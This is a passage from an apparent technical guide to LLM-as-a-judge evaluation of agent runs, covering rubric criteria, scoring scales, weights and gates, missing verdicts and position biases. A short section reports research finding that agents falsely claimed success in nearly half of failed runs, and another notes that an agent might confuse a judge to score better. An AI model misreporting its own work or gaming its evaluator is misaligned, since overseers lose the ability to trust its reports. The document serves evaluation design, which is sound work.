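Here p is the code's score and ℓ is the judge's, and the mean covers all four metrics and all plans. In one task, a customer asks whether a purchase is unusual for them. The correct plan analyses the time of the purchase, then the amount, then combines the results. The agent's plan reversed the first two steps, which makes no difference because neither depends on the other. The code gave it 0.33 for order because only the third call was in the expected position, while the judge QwQ-32B gave it 1. They agreed on the other three metrics, so the judge's alignment was (1 + 1 + 0.33 + 1)/4, or 83.3%,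 even though its verdict on order was reasonable.

The first two columns of results below are averages of the published figures over all 30 pairings of a judge with a plan-writing model. The last column shows what a judge would get by giving every plan full marks.

| Difficulty | Correct plan supplied | No plan supplied | Full marks every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.9% | 90.5% | 88.9% |
| Medium | 85.8% | 86.5% | 84.6% |
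| Hard | 80.9% | 78.6% | 75.5% |

From easy to hard tasks, alignment fell by 11.9 points when judges didn't have the correct plan and by 8.0 points when they did. Verma and colleagues report that alignment on hard tasks without the plan was 77–82% for all six judges. Each judge's average does fall in that range, from 77.9% to 79.7%, but results for individual pairings of a judge and a plan-writing model range from 69.0% to 84.6%, depending mainly on which model wrote the plans.

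Verma and colleagues describe this as a ceiling that more capable judges can't overcome. The last column suggests that much of the 77–82% instead reflects the quality of the plans, so it is weak evidence of how well the judges could find mistakes. A judge that always gives 1 would have an alignment equal to the code's average score for the plans. For hard plans by Llama 3.3 70B, that would be about 84.5%, and the best real judges reached 84.6%. The prompt without a reference also told judges to give full marks by default. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to 0.5, alignment rose by no more than 1 point for the three strongest plan writers, but by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest.

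Supplying the correct plan improved alignment for QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B but lowered it by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effect also depended on task difficulty. GPT-5.4's average fell from 91.0% to 88.4% on easy tasks but rose from 79.7% to 80.8% on hard ones.

Verma and colleagues attribute the losses to judges relying too much on the reference, especially on its order of calls. To test this, they gave two judges the correct plan for a different task. Gemini's alignment stayed within 1.8 points of what it was with the right plan, so the mere presence of a reference in the prompt seems to have changed its scoring. That could be over-reliance, or Gemini may score differently when the prompt is longer. QwQ-32B did about as well with the wrong plan as with none, which suggests it detected that the plan was irrelevant.

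Turning on QwQ-32B's reasoning changed alignment by at most 0.3 points. Changing the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, moved it by at most 0.6 points in the pairings tested. Asking for a structured score on each metric instead of a free-form verdict raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points in one pairing. In a second pairing the gain was smaller, and alignment fell on hard tasks.

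The same study shows how scoring against a reference plan can penalise a valid alternative. Human reviewers checked the code's scores for 120 hard plans and agreed with 92.7% of them overall, but with only 82.5% of the parameter scores. Most of the disagreements about parameters arose because the code deducted marks for extra parameters that the tool allowed. Some disagreements about tool choice involved two tools that did the same job under different names. Each plan had only one reviewer, so these figures are approximate.

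A reference answer avoids most of this problem because it doesn't prescribe a route, but it can go out of date, as a reference itinerary for the Denver trip could. Guo and colleagues note that their answers to time-sensitive questions were correct when annotators recorded them. References work best for facts and requirements that every good answer must share. If evaluators supply a plan, they should tell the judge in the prompt that it is one acceptable route, and to penalise a different order only when one step depends on another.

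### When the agent's own account is wrong

Advani found that agents falsely reported success in nearly half of their failed runs on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. Five judge models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, were only slightly better than chance at telling these runs from real successes.

The full trace doesn't remove this risk, because the agent wrote part of it. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* notes that deleting the agent's commentary is only a partial fix, since the agent also chose which tools to call. The judge should treat each statement in the final answer as a claim to check against the tool outputs and the final state. If an agent says it has refunded $40, the trace should contain a successful $40 refund call, and the payment record should show the same amount. If neither is available, the judge should mark the claim as unverified.

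## Writing the criteria and the scoring scale

A criterion such as "the plan is good" leaves each judge to decide what "good" means, so two careful judges can disagree about the same trace. Rubric writers usually split a criterion like this into narrower ones that a judge can settle with a single piece of evidence each.

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, required criteria that test one thing each, don't overlap, and make sense without the reference answer. For example, "Calculates the length of side AB" has to be written as "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters", because otherwise the judge would have to know the right length. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that research a question and write a report, also asked for dates, units and tolerances. If the user wants about 100 words, for example, the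 criterion might accept 80 to 120.

### Rewriting a criterion for the Denver task

MCP-Bench scores task fulfilment in the Denver task with one general criterion, the share of requirements completed. These five yes/no items could replace it:

| Item | Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Parks | The itinerary visits parks A, B and C (the author fills in the three closest by drive time) | Final answer |
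| Rain | Every day with a forecast chance of rain above 50% has a warning | Weather Data output |
| Drive times | The drive time for each leg is within 10 minutes of the Google Maps figure | Google Maps output |
| Campsites | Each of the six nights has a campsite that the parks server returned | National Parks output |
| Closures | The itinerary mentions every current closure in the three parks | National Parks output |

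Drive times from Denver barely change, so the rubric's author can look up the three parks once and name them in the rubric. Forecasts and closures do change, so those items refer to the tool outputs instead. This creates a loophole, because an agent that never requests the park alerts leaves the judge with no closures to check. The closures item should therefore say that the agent fails if it didn't request the alerts.

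After the rewrite, an itinerary could now pass all five items and still make a miserable holiday, with nine hours of driving on the second day. The items also give no partial credit, so an itinerary with one wrong drive time scores the same as one with eight. A criterion from *LifeSearch* has the same problem. It requires a report on the software Dify to state that a workflow can start with user input or a trigger, and that the two are mutually exclusive. One report gave both options but didn't say that they exclude each other, so it failed the whole item. Splitting the criterion in two would have given the report credit for the part it got right.

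Whoever writes the criteria may also leave out something important that the user didn't ask for. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark for research agents, includes such implicit requirements. For instance, an explanation of a medical treatment should mention side effects even if the user didn't ask about them. One expert drafts the criteria for each task, a second works through them with the first, and a third reviews the result.

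This takes a lot of time. Sharma and colleagues spent over 2,800 hours on 101 tasks, or about 28 hours each, including writing the tasks. MCP-Bench uses the same six general criteria for all 104 of its tasks, while the five items above work for only one.

Graders can disagree even on specific yes/no criteria. Experts grading reports for *LifeSearch* initially disagreed on 65 of 402 criteria, or 16%. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers disagreed on only 5.5% of 200 criteria, perhaps because exam answers are easier to mark than research reports. Patel and colleagues ran several judge models on each rubric to find unclear wording, then rewrote the criteria on which the judges consistently reported low confidence.

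### Yes/no items, short scales and ten-point scales

A yes/no item has only two levels, but a rubric of 20 equally weighted items can produce 21 different totals. An evaluator who wants finer scores can therefore add items instead of lengthening the scale. A ten-point scale gives more detail on a single criterion only if the judge can tell neighbouring scores apart. MCP-Bench's score bands each cover two or three scores, so the description of the 7–8 band doesn't help a judge choose between 7 and 8.

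Sharma and colleagues compared yes/no grading with a three-level version that allowed partial credit. They measured agreement with human graders by macro F1, which averages a judge's F1 score over the possible verdicts. Agreement was about 0.72–0.76 with two levels and 0.53–0.57 with three. Part of this gap comes from the measure itself, because random guessing would score about 0.5 with two levels and 0.33 with three if the verdicts were evenly spread. The judges were still further above chance with two levels, but the raw scores exaggerate how much the middle level reduced agreement.

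*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that human and model ratings agreed most on a 0–5 scale and least on a 0–10 scale, with the 0–100 scale in between. Twelve graduate students and six language models used the three scales to rate 150 items from six existing benchmarks, none of which involved agent traces. The study compared the average human rating with the average model rating, using a measure that requires the numbers themselves to match, not just the ranking.

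The 0–100 scale did better than 0–10, so these results don't show that fewer levels are better. Raters could also use fractions on every scale, so someone who wanted to give 7 out of 10 could give 3.5 out of 5. The range of numbers alone seems to have changed where people and models placed their scores. The best scale also differed between benchmarks. An evaluator who changes the scale should check the judge again rather than just convert the old scores.

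A scale of any length needs descriptions of its levels, often called anchors. *PersonalPlan* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) scores tutoring plans with anchors at 1, 3 and 5. A plan gets 5 if it meets all the listed conditions, 3 if it misses one, and 1 if it misses two or more. This is close to a set of yes/no items, but the conditions are combined into one score.

A short scale with anchors can also recover some of what the Denver rewrite lost. For the pace of the trip, it might be:

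- 0: at least one day's plan can't be completed in a day.
- 1: every day is feasible, but at least one has more than five hours of driving.
- 2: every day is feasible, and none has more than five hours of driving.

The five-hour limit is arbitrary, but readers can see it and object to it, which they can't do when a judge applies an unstated standard for a comfortable pace. For most agent tasks, yes/no items are the best default, with a short scale for qualities that vary by degree. I would use a ten-point scale only if its author could describe all ten levels.

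### What the RAND comparison found

More elaborate grading methods don't necessarily improve accuracy. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, tested five methods on material that experts had already scored:

- Single rubric: the judge gets the whole rubric in one prompt and returns one score.
- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric with more detailed rules and examples.
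- List of items: the judge gives a yes/no verdict on each item in a separate call, and code adds them up.
- Criteria decomposition: a model splits the rubric into subcriteria, and an algorithm sets their weights using synthetic examples.
- Prompt optimisation: software called DSPy searches for a better prompt, also using synthetic examples.

The four benchmarks cover school essays (PERSUADE), responses to harmful requests (HarmBench), biology answers (BioTAQ) and 70 runs in which agents tried to order DNA through a supplier's software (TwistDNA). The table gives the average gap between the judge's score and the experts' score as a percentage of the scale, averaged over the five judge models. Lower is better, and a dash marks an untested combination.

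| Method | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 12.9 | 11.9 | 16.8 | 5.8 |
| Metaprompting | 13.5 | 45.4 | 18.2 | 11.7 |
| List of items | – | – | 14.6 | 9.2 |
| Criteria decomposition | 15.6 | 25.7 | – | – |
| Prompt optimisation | 25.8 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 19.0 |

The single rubric had the lowest average error on three benchmarks. On BioTAQ, the list of items did better, mainly because it helped weaker judges. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 12.0% to 14.4%, which is within the margin of error. BioTAQ questions have up to 22 items each, and Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle with many criteria in one prompt. On the agent runs in TwistDNA, however, the list increased the error of all five judges.

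The report's main result is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. The baselines also used the single rubric but with weaker judges, GPT-4.1 nano for TwistDNA and an older model called Prometheus for HarmBench, so the reduction mostly reflects the choice of judge rather than the benefit of the method. The table is better evidence about the methods.

The comparison also somewhat favours the single rubric, because the experts scored with the original rubrics and any rewrite could move the judge away from the standard they applied. Some of the worst results seem to come from broken prompts. With prompt optimisation, four of the five judges had exactly the same error on TwistDNA, 18.8%, which suggests that they were returning the same scores.

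These results are not evidence against yes/no criteria that experts write for a particular task, because a model wrote the subcriteria in the decomposition method. The judges were also older models without extended reasoning. Still, an evaluator who has a good rubric should try it unchanged first, and adopt a more complicated method only if its scores agree better with experts' scores on the same task.

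### Weights and gates

Once the judge has returned its verdicts, the evaluator has to combine them. *LifeSearch* uses a weighted pass rate:

s = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and yᵢ is 1 if the report satisfies it and 0 if it doesn't. Annotators choose weights between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1. The benchmark score is the plain average of s over all tasks, so every task counts equally, however many criteria it has.

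Here are two invented runs of the Denver task, with invented weights:

| Criterion | Weight | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parks | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Rain | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Drive times | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Campsites | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Closures | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Weighted score | | 3.0/4.0 = 0.75 | 2.8/4.0 = 0.70 |

Run A sends the user to a closed park and still beats run B. This failure lowers the score even less in a longer rubric. *LifeSearch* has about 20 criteria per task, so suppose we add 15 more with a weight of 0.5 each, and run A satisfies them all. Its score rises to 10.5/11.5, or 0.91. *LifeSearch* also labels each criterion "must have" or "nice to have". The judge receives these labels, but the formula uses only the weights, so a report can miss a must-have and still score well.

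Sharma and colleagues use weights from −5 to 5, with negative weights for mistakes such as false statements. With a heavier weight or a penalty, a failure lowers the score more, but enough minor successes can still outweigh it. A hard gate prevents this by multiplying the weighted score by g, which is 1 if the run satisfies every critical criterion and 0 otherwise. If the closure item is a gate, run A scores 0 and run B still scores 0.70. A milder version caps the score of a run that fails a critical criterion, for example at 0.5.

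*τ-bench* has a gate of this kind, since its reward multiplies the database check by the reply check. Ren and colleagues use gates within individual checks in *SaaSBench*. A security check scores 0 if any of its steps fails, while a check on an ordinary workflow gives partial credit. They also make some checks depend on others, so if the application never starts, every check that needs it running scores 0.

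Gates also increase the effect of the judge's mistakes. Suppose a rubric has three gates and the judge wrongly fails each one 5% of the time. If these errors are independent, 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of flawless runs will score 0. The judge that *LifeSearch* selected disagreed with the experts' final verdict on about 16% of criteria, which is too often for a gate that depends on one verdict. A rubric should have few gates, and code or a person should confirm a failure where possible.

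Splitting one criterion into several also gives it more weight. If the five Denver items replaced task fulfilment in an equally weighted rubric, that part of the score would count five times as much as before. Averaging the five items into one score first avoids this. Overlapping criteria also give extra weight to whatever they share, such as the redundant calls that several MCP-Bench criteria penalise.

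Patel and colleagues add another kind of weight by multiplying each criterion's score by the judge's confidence in it, then dividing the total by the number of criteria. A satisfied criterion with a confidence of 0.6 adds 0.6 to the total, while an unsatisfied one adds 0 at any confidence. The judge's doubt can therefore lower a score but never raise it. Dividing by the sum of the confidences instead would remove this asymmetry.

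### One criterion per call or all at once

MCP-Bench's judge scores all six criteria in one call, while *LifeSearch* makes a separate call for each criterion. With 4,014 criteria, 12 agents and three runs per task, *LifeSearch* needs about 144,500 calls. Grading each report in a single call would take about 7,300.

The cost of scoring each criterion separately depends mainly on the length of the evidence. Suppose a trace has 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and providers bill by) and the rubric has 20 criteria of 100 tokens each. Scoring all the criteria in one call takes 52,000 input tokens. Twenty separate calls take just over a million, because each one repeats the trace. Many providers charge less for input that repeats the start of an earlier call, so putting the trace first and the criterion last can lower the cost.

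The main argument for scoring each criterion in a separate call is that it keeps one score from influencing another. In a joint call, a judge that has just found false drive times may mark down the campsites because of them. Wen and colleagues query each part of a score separately to guard against this. But separate calls can produce contradictory verdicts, for example if the judge accepts a drive time under one criterion and rejects it under another.

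The RAND results don't settle the question, because the list of items changed both the number of calls and the form of the verdict. An evaluator can test for contamination by changing one drive time in a copy of the trace and checking whether the campsite verdict changes more often than it does between repeated reads of the original. If it does, separate calls are probably worth the money. A cheaper compromise is to group criteria that use the same evidence, such as the two Denver items that rely on the parks server.

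### Missing and malformed verdicts

A judge call can time out or return a reply that the scoring program can't read. The evaluator should retry the call, but also needs a rule for cases where no retry produces a verdict.

Ren and colleagues remove a failed judge call from both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose a third Denver run fails the campsite item and passes the parks, rain and closure items, but the judge never returns a verdict on drive times. The satisfied criteria have a total weight of 2.5, so the score under their rule is 2.5/3.2, or 0.78. If the missing verdict counts as zero, the score is 2.5/4.0, or 0.63. With a real verdict, the run would have scored 0.83 if it passed the drive-times item and 0.63 if it failed.

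If a fraction m of the total weight is missing, dropping it gives a score 1/(1 − m) times as high as counting it as zero. Here m is 0.2, so the score is 25% higher. Dropping the verdict amounts to assuming that the run would have done as well on the missing criterion as on the others. That is reasonable if judge calls fail at random. It inflates the agent's score if the judge fails mostly on long, chaotic traces, or if something in the agent's output causes the failure.

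Wen and colleagues take the opposite approach in one of their measures, which checks whether a tutor gives away the answer. If the program can't read the judge's verdict, they assume the tutor gave away everything. The tutor therefore gains nothing by confusing the judge, but it is also penalised for the judge's errors.

The best way to score a missing result depends on what caused it. When an application doesn't start, Ren and colleagues score the checks that depend on it as 0 and keep them in the denominator, because the agent caused the problem. They drop a check only when the judge call fails or someone has switched the judge off, and they log how many points they removed. The same reasoning applies to a claim that the judge marks as unverified. The item fails if the agent should have supplied the evidence, but if the evaluator cut the evidence from the trace, the evaluator should restore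 it and run the judge again.

A few missing results can change a ranking. In *GIM*, 2.3% of GPT-5.4's attempts at its highest reasoning setting failed, and counting them as zero put it below the same model at a lower setting. Treating them as missing reversed the order. Those were answers missing from the tested model, but verdicts missing from a judge would distort an average in the same way. When the choice between zero and missing changes the order of agents, the evaluator should publish both scores.

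A judge can also return a score outside the permitted range. Ren and colleagues change such scores to the nearest limit of the range. If a judge misreads a ten-point scale as a percentage and returns 45, this turns a poor score into full marks. It is safer to reject the reply and ask the judge again.

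## How the order of items in the prompt changes the score

An evaluator who has written a rubric still has to put its parts in some order, and the judge's scores can depend on which order that is. Researchers have described three such effects, and it is easy to mix them up. Here they are for the Denver task:

| Effect | Miniature prompt | A change that shouldn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-order bias | "Which itinerary is better? First itinerary: [run A]. Second itinerary: [run B]." | Showing run B first |
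| Score-option-order bias | "How complete is the itinerary? Score 1: mostly missing. Score 2: partly complete. Score 3: complete." | Listing score 3 first |
| Criterion-order bias | "Score the itinerary from 1 to 10 on each of these: task fulfilment, grounding, parameter accuracy." | Listing parameter accuracy first |

When a judge scores a single run, answer-order bias can't arise because it needs two answers, but score-option-order bias can. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that a judge picking from a list of described scores is in effect answering a multiple-choice question, and may favour an option because of its place in the list. Criterion-order bias can also affect a single run, but only if the judge scores several criteria in the same call. MCP-Bench's prompt has six criteria, each with its own score bands, so both biases could affect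 its scores.

### Early findings on answer order

Most of the research is about the order of the answers being compared. Zheng and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 twice on each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions to get pairs of similar answers, then had three LLM judges compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. When the order changed a verdict, all three more often favoured whichever answer came first. The test was hard because even people couldn't always tell the answers apart.

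Claude-v1's preference for the first answer was partly a preference for the name that the prompt gave the first assistant. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the two assistants, Claude-v1's consistency (how often it gave the same verdict in both orders) rose to 56%, and it favoured the second answer more often than the first. Adding three example judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but made each call four times as expensive.

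Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, showed that answer order can badly distort a comparison between two models. They had GPT-4 and ChatGPT judge answers from Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT to 80 questions, and instructed both judges not to let the order affect their verdict. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna won 51% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 24% when it came second. With ChatGPT as the judge, the bias was much larger and favored the second answer, so Vicuna won 2.5% when it came first and 82.5% when it came second.

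The order of the answers changed GPT-4's verdict more often when they were close in quality. Swapping them changed the verdict on 46% of the questions when Vicuna was compared with ChatGPT, but on only 5% when it was compared with the weaker Alpaca-13B. A simple model explains why. Suppose one answer deserves d more points than the other, and the judge adds p points to whichever comes first. The better answer then leads by d + p when it comes first and by d − p when it comes second, so the verdict flips if p is larger than d. A bias of one point can therefore reverse close comparisons without affecting lopsided ones.

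### Newer measurements

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, studied answer-order bias more systematically, using two measures that *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) explains. Position consistency is how often a judge picks the same answer after a swap, and preference fairness measures how far it favours one position. If a judge changed its verdict after a swap on 40% of pairs, but favoured the first answer in half of those and the second in the other half, it would be unreliable on any one pair, but its errors would largely cancel over many pairs. A judge that always leaned towards the first answer would help whichever agent the evaluator listed first. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the main finding of *Judging the Judges* is that the bias depends on the task and is strongest when the answers are close in quality.

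Later models are still biased by the order of the answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the two answers in each of 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 25% of the pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B.

The direction of position bias can differ between studies, even for the same judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), on 21 of 29 questions, GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer most of the time. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, it chose the same position in both orders on 300 pairs, and in 273 of them it chose the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in 794 of 795 such pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 68 of 106.

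The layout of the prompt may explain some of these differences. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. They kept the summaries to about the same length and put the article either before or after them. Judges had to pick a winner. This table shows how often each judge chose the same position in both orders, as a percentage of all pairs:

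| Judge | Article before: chose first | Article before: chose second | Article after: chose first | Article after: chose second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |

In seven of the eight cases, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with the article first. Testing one prompt is therefore not enough to label a judge "first-biased". An evaluator comparing two agent runs could also try putting the task description after the traces instead of before them.

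### The swap test and what to do when the verdict flips

The swap test checks for answer-order bias in any pairwise comparison. The evaluator calls the judge once with run A first and once with run B first, keeping everything else the same, and checks whether the same run wins both times. If the judge picks the run in first position both times, its verdicts contradict each other, so at least one is wrong.

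There are several ways to handle a flipped verdict:

- Call it a tie. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when the judge preferred the same answer in both orders.
- Average the scores, if the judge gives them. Suppose run A gets 8 and run B gets 6 when A comes first, but A gets 6 and B gets 7 when B comes first. The averages are 7 and 6.5, so A wins narrowly.
- Ask a person to decide, which makes most sense when the result matters and flips are rare.

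When the judge's verdict changes after the two items are swapped, calling the result a tie is the safest default because it doesn't count a preference for a position as a win. However, a strongly biased judge will produce many ties. The evaluator should report the number of ties and keep those pairs in the results, because dropping them would leave mostly easy comparisons and make the judge look more reliable than it is.

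In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested how often averaged scores agreed with the majority vote of three human annotators. They compared six scores per answer without balancing the order with three scores in each order, which cost the same. Balancing raised GPT-4's accuracy from 60.9% to 62.5% and ChatGPT's from 55.6% to 58.7%. These gains are small, and the test used only 80 questions. When they also sent the 20% of cases with the most mixed verdicts to people, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 73.8%. However, those people appear to have been the same annotators whose majority vote defined the right answer, so much of that gain came from counting their own verdicts as correct.

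A verdict can also flip because of ordinary randomness, so the evaluator can repeat some comparisons without swapping the order to see how often that happens. If verdicts change on 10% of pairs when the prompt is identical and on 30% after a swap, order probably accounts for most of the extra changes. Repeating the same prompt can't replace the swap test, because a judge can be consistent and still be biased by position. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had the highest agreement between repeated reads of any judge, at 0.992, but was among the most biased by position.

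Zarei and colleagues found that when judges gave one overall verdict, adding an "equal" option made them less consistent when the order changed in six of eight cases. Judges often called a pair equal in one order and picked a winner in the other.

The option to call two summaries equal worked better when judges compared them on one criterion at a time and wrote an analysis first. Together, the option and the analysis cut inconsistency by 44–65% compared with using neither. But much of this consistency came from judges calling the summaries equal in both orders, which they did in 51–67% of comparisons. They picked the same winner in both orders in only 9–29%. Zarei and colleagues didn't check whether people would also have called those summaries equal.

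A verdict that stays the same when the two summaries are swapped can still be wrong. For example, a judge that always picks the longer summary gives the same verdict in both orders. Before Zarei and colleagues controlled the length of the summaries, the longer one won about 74% of decided comparisons.

### What Li and colleagues tested

When a judge scores a single run, there is no second answer to swap, but the evaluator can change the rest of the prompt. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) studied such changes in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, after adding one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt of a judge for a financial advice assistant shifted the scores of unrelated answers.

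Their baseline prompt contained one criterion, with descriptions of scores 1 to 5 in ascending order and no reference answer. They then changed one of three things:

- The order of the score descriptions, to descending (5 to 1) or random.
- The labels, from the numbers 1 to 5 to letter grades (E to A) or Roman numerals (i to v).
- The reference answer, by adding one with a stated score between 1 and 5.

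The experiments used five judges and four datasets of responses to instructions, none of which were agent traces. BiGGen Bench has 2,780 responses and FLASK has 2,001, all with human scores. MT-Bench and Vicuna Bench have 320 each, and the judges' scores on these were compared with GPT-4.1's, so "accuracy" there means agreement with another model.

The table shows the share of scores that differed from the baseline, averaged from the published figures for each dataset. The last column covers only BiGGen Bench and FLASK, because the other two datasets have no reference answers.

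| Judge | Descending order | Random order | Letter grades | Roman numerals | Reference scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23% | 24% | 19% | 18% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25% | 34% | 21% | 21% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 29% | 27% | 35% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 29% | 28% | 25% | 21% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 35% | 31% | 35% | 39% |

Reordering the descriptions changed about a quarter of GPT-4o's scores and more than a third of Qwen3-8B's. Most changes were small. GPT-4o's scores moved by an average of 0.19 to 0.34 points, depending on the dataset and the order. Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to limit randomness, but they don't report how often scores changed when they repeated the same prompt, so some of the differences may not be caused by the reordering.

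The effect on accuracy was much smaller. Changes to order and labels moved GPT-4o's correlations with the standard scores by at most 0.032 across 32 comparisons. Qwen3-8B was less stable, mainly on Vicuna Bench, where every such change lowered its rank correlation by more than 0.05 and random order lowered it by 0.15. Its correlations on the other three datasets moved by at most 0.043. Li and colleagues found that, on the two datasets with reference answers, changing the score attached to the reference had a stronger and more regular effect than changing the order or labels.

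A quarter of the scores can change while their correlation with human scores stays almost the same, because some move closer to the human score and others move further away. Someone ranking many agents over hundreds of tasks might never notice these changes, but they matter much more to someone who uses a single score to decide whether a run passes.

The unusual prompts sometimes improved agreement with humans. Descending order raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores from 0.567 to 0.584 on BiGGen Bench and from 0.553 to 0.575 on FLASK. Li and colleagues therefore recommend trying descending order or letter grades, but the gains are small and vary by judge. Letter grades helped DeepSeek-V3 in most comparisons but lowered both of GPT-4o's correlations on MT-Bench. Evaluators should test these changes against human scores with the same judge before adopting them.

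When a reference answer changes a score, the change may be a correction, because the reference gives the judge new information. Li and colleagues added reference answers for scores 1 to 4, using GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, one to write them and the other to check them. With these weaker references, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give scores close to the reference's score. A reference with full marks didn't have this effect and gave the best or nearly the best accuracy on both datasets. This supports attaching an excellent answer to the rubric instead of a mediocre one.

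### The citation in MCP-Bench

In MCP-Bench, Wang and colleagues justify their shuffling by citing Li and colleagues for judges' sensitivity to "the ordering of rubric dimensions". But Li and colleagues put only one dimension, or criterion, in each prompt and changed the order of the score descriptions within it. They therefore measured score-option-order bias, not criterion-order bias.

MCP-Bench shuffles the axes and criteria but not the score bands within each criterion, so it doesn't address the bias described in the paper it cites. If o4-mini favours a band because it comes first or last, that preference can affect all five scoring runs, and averaging the scores won't remove it.

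Li and colleagues advise against putting the score descriptions in a fully random order. They say this makes the prompt less coherent and tends to reduce accuracy for all the judges. Their results are more mixed. Random order lowered all eight correlations for Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small, but raised five of eight for GPT-4o.

This advice applies to a single prompt that lists the scores out of order, such as 3, 1, 5, 2, 4. It isn't evidence against MCP-Bench's method, because criteria have no natural order and MCP-Bench averages over several orders. Li and colleagues mention averaging repeated scores as a possible remedy, but say it still needs testing.

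The paper therefore neither supports nor undermines MCP-Bench's procedure. Xu and colleagues provided better evidence after the benchmark's release in August 2025. They tested the order of criteria directly and found that it changes scores.

### Why order might matter

Li and colleagues leave the causes open. Other researchers have proposed two main explanations, and both could be true.

One reason the order changes the score is that models pick some positions in a list more often than others. Xu and colleagues tested this by arranging the score options so that each score appeared equally often in each of five positions. A judge with no position bias would pick each position 20% of the time. When scoring summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first only 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B was biased towards the first. Both models were given the same prompts, so their opposite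 biases must come from the models themselves.

The preference is hard to remove. When Xu and colleagues rewrote the list of options as ordinary prose, the preference became about a fifth stronger on average. Telling judges to ignore the order and changing the temperature each made almost no difference. Increasing reasoning effort had uneven effects. Adding worked examples for both ends of the scale helped most, weakening the preference by about a third.

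These results show that the preference exists and that the list format doesn't cause it, but they don't explain what does. Zheng and colleagues suspected the training data or the models' left-to-right processing of text, but didn't test either. For answer order, Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't easily tell which answer is better. Their evidence is indirect. The pairs of summaries on which verdicts flipped were barely more alike in wording than the other pairs, though two summaries can differ in wording and still be equally good.

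The other explanation is that earlier scores influence later ones. A language model writes its reply one piece at a time, and each piece depends on what it has already written. A low score for task fulfilment may therefore lower the score for grounding, but only if task fulfilment is scored first.

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in one reply. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. This gap alone doesn't show that the first score influenced the second, because GPT-4 may have based both on one overall judgment of the summary. The experts also gave most summaries high marks for consistency, which limits how strongly their scores could correlate.

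A second experiment by Stureborg and colleagues tests order more directly. They placed the coherence score first, second, third or fourth in GPT-3.5's reply and measured how well it agreed with experts' scores. The rank correlations were 0.400, 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368, respectively. Agreement was lower when coherence came later, as this explanation predicts, but the drop was small and the model is now old.

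Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested a related effect by telling judges that a text was a revision and had previously received a low score. They chose the earlier score at random, regardless of the text's quality. Seven of eight judges gave lower scores than they did without this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points on a 0–5 scale and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. In the case where they tried remedies, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the information reduced the effect.

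This makes it more plausible that a score in the judge's own reply could affect the next one, but here the earlier score came from outside the judge's reply and was for the same text as a whole rather than for another criterion. The prompt also contained an attempt number and called the text a revision, so the score wasn't the only thing that changed. In the few cases examined more closely, it made little difference how low the earlier score was.

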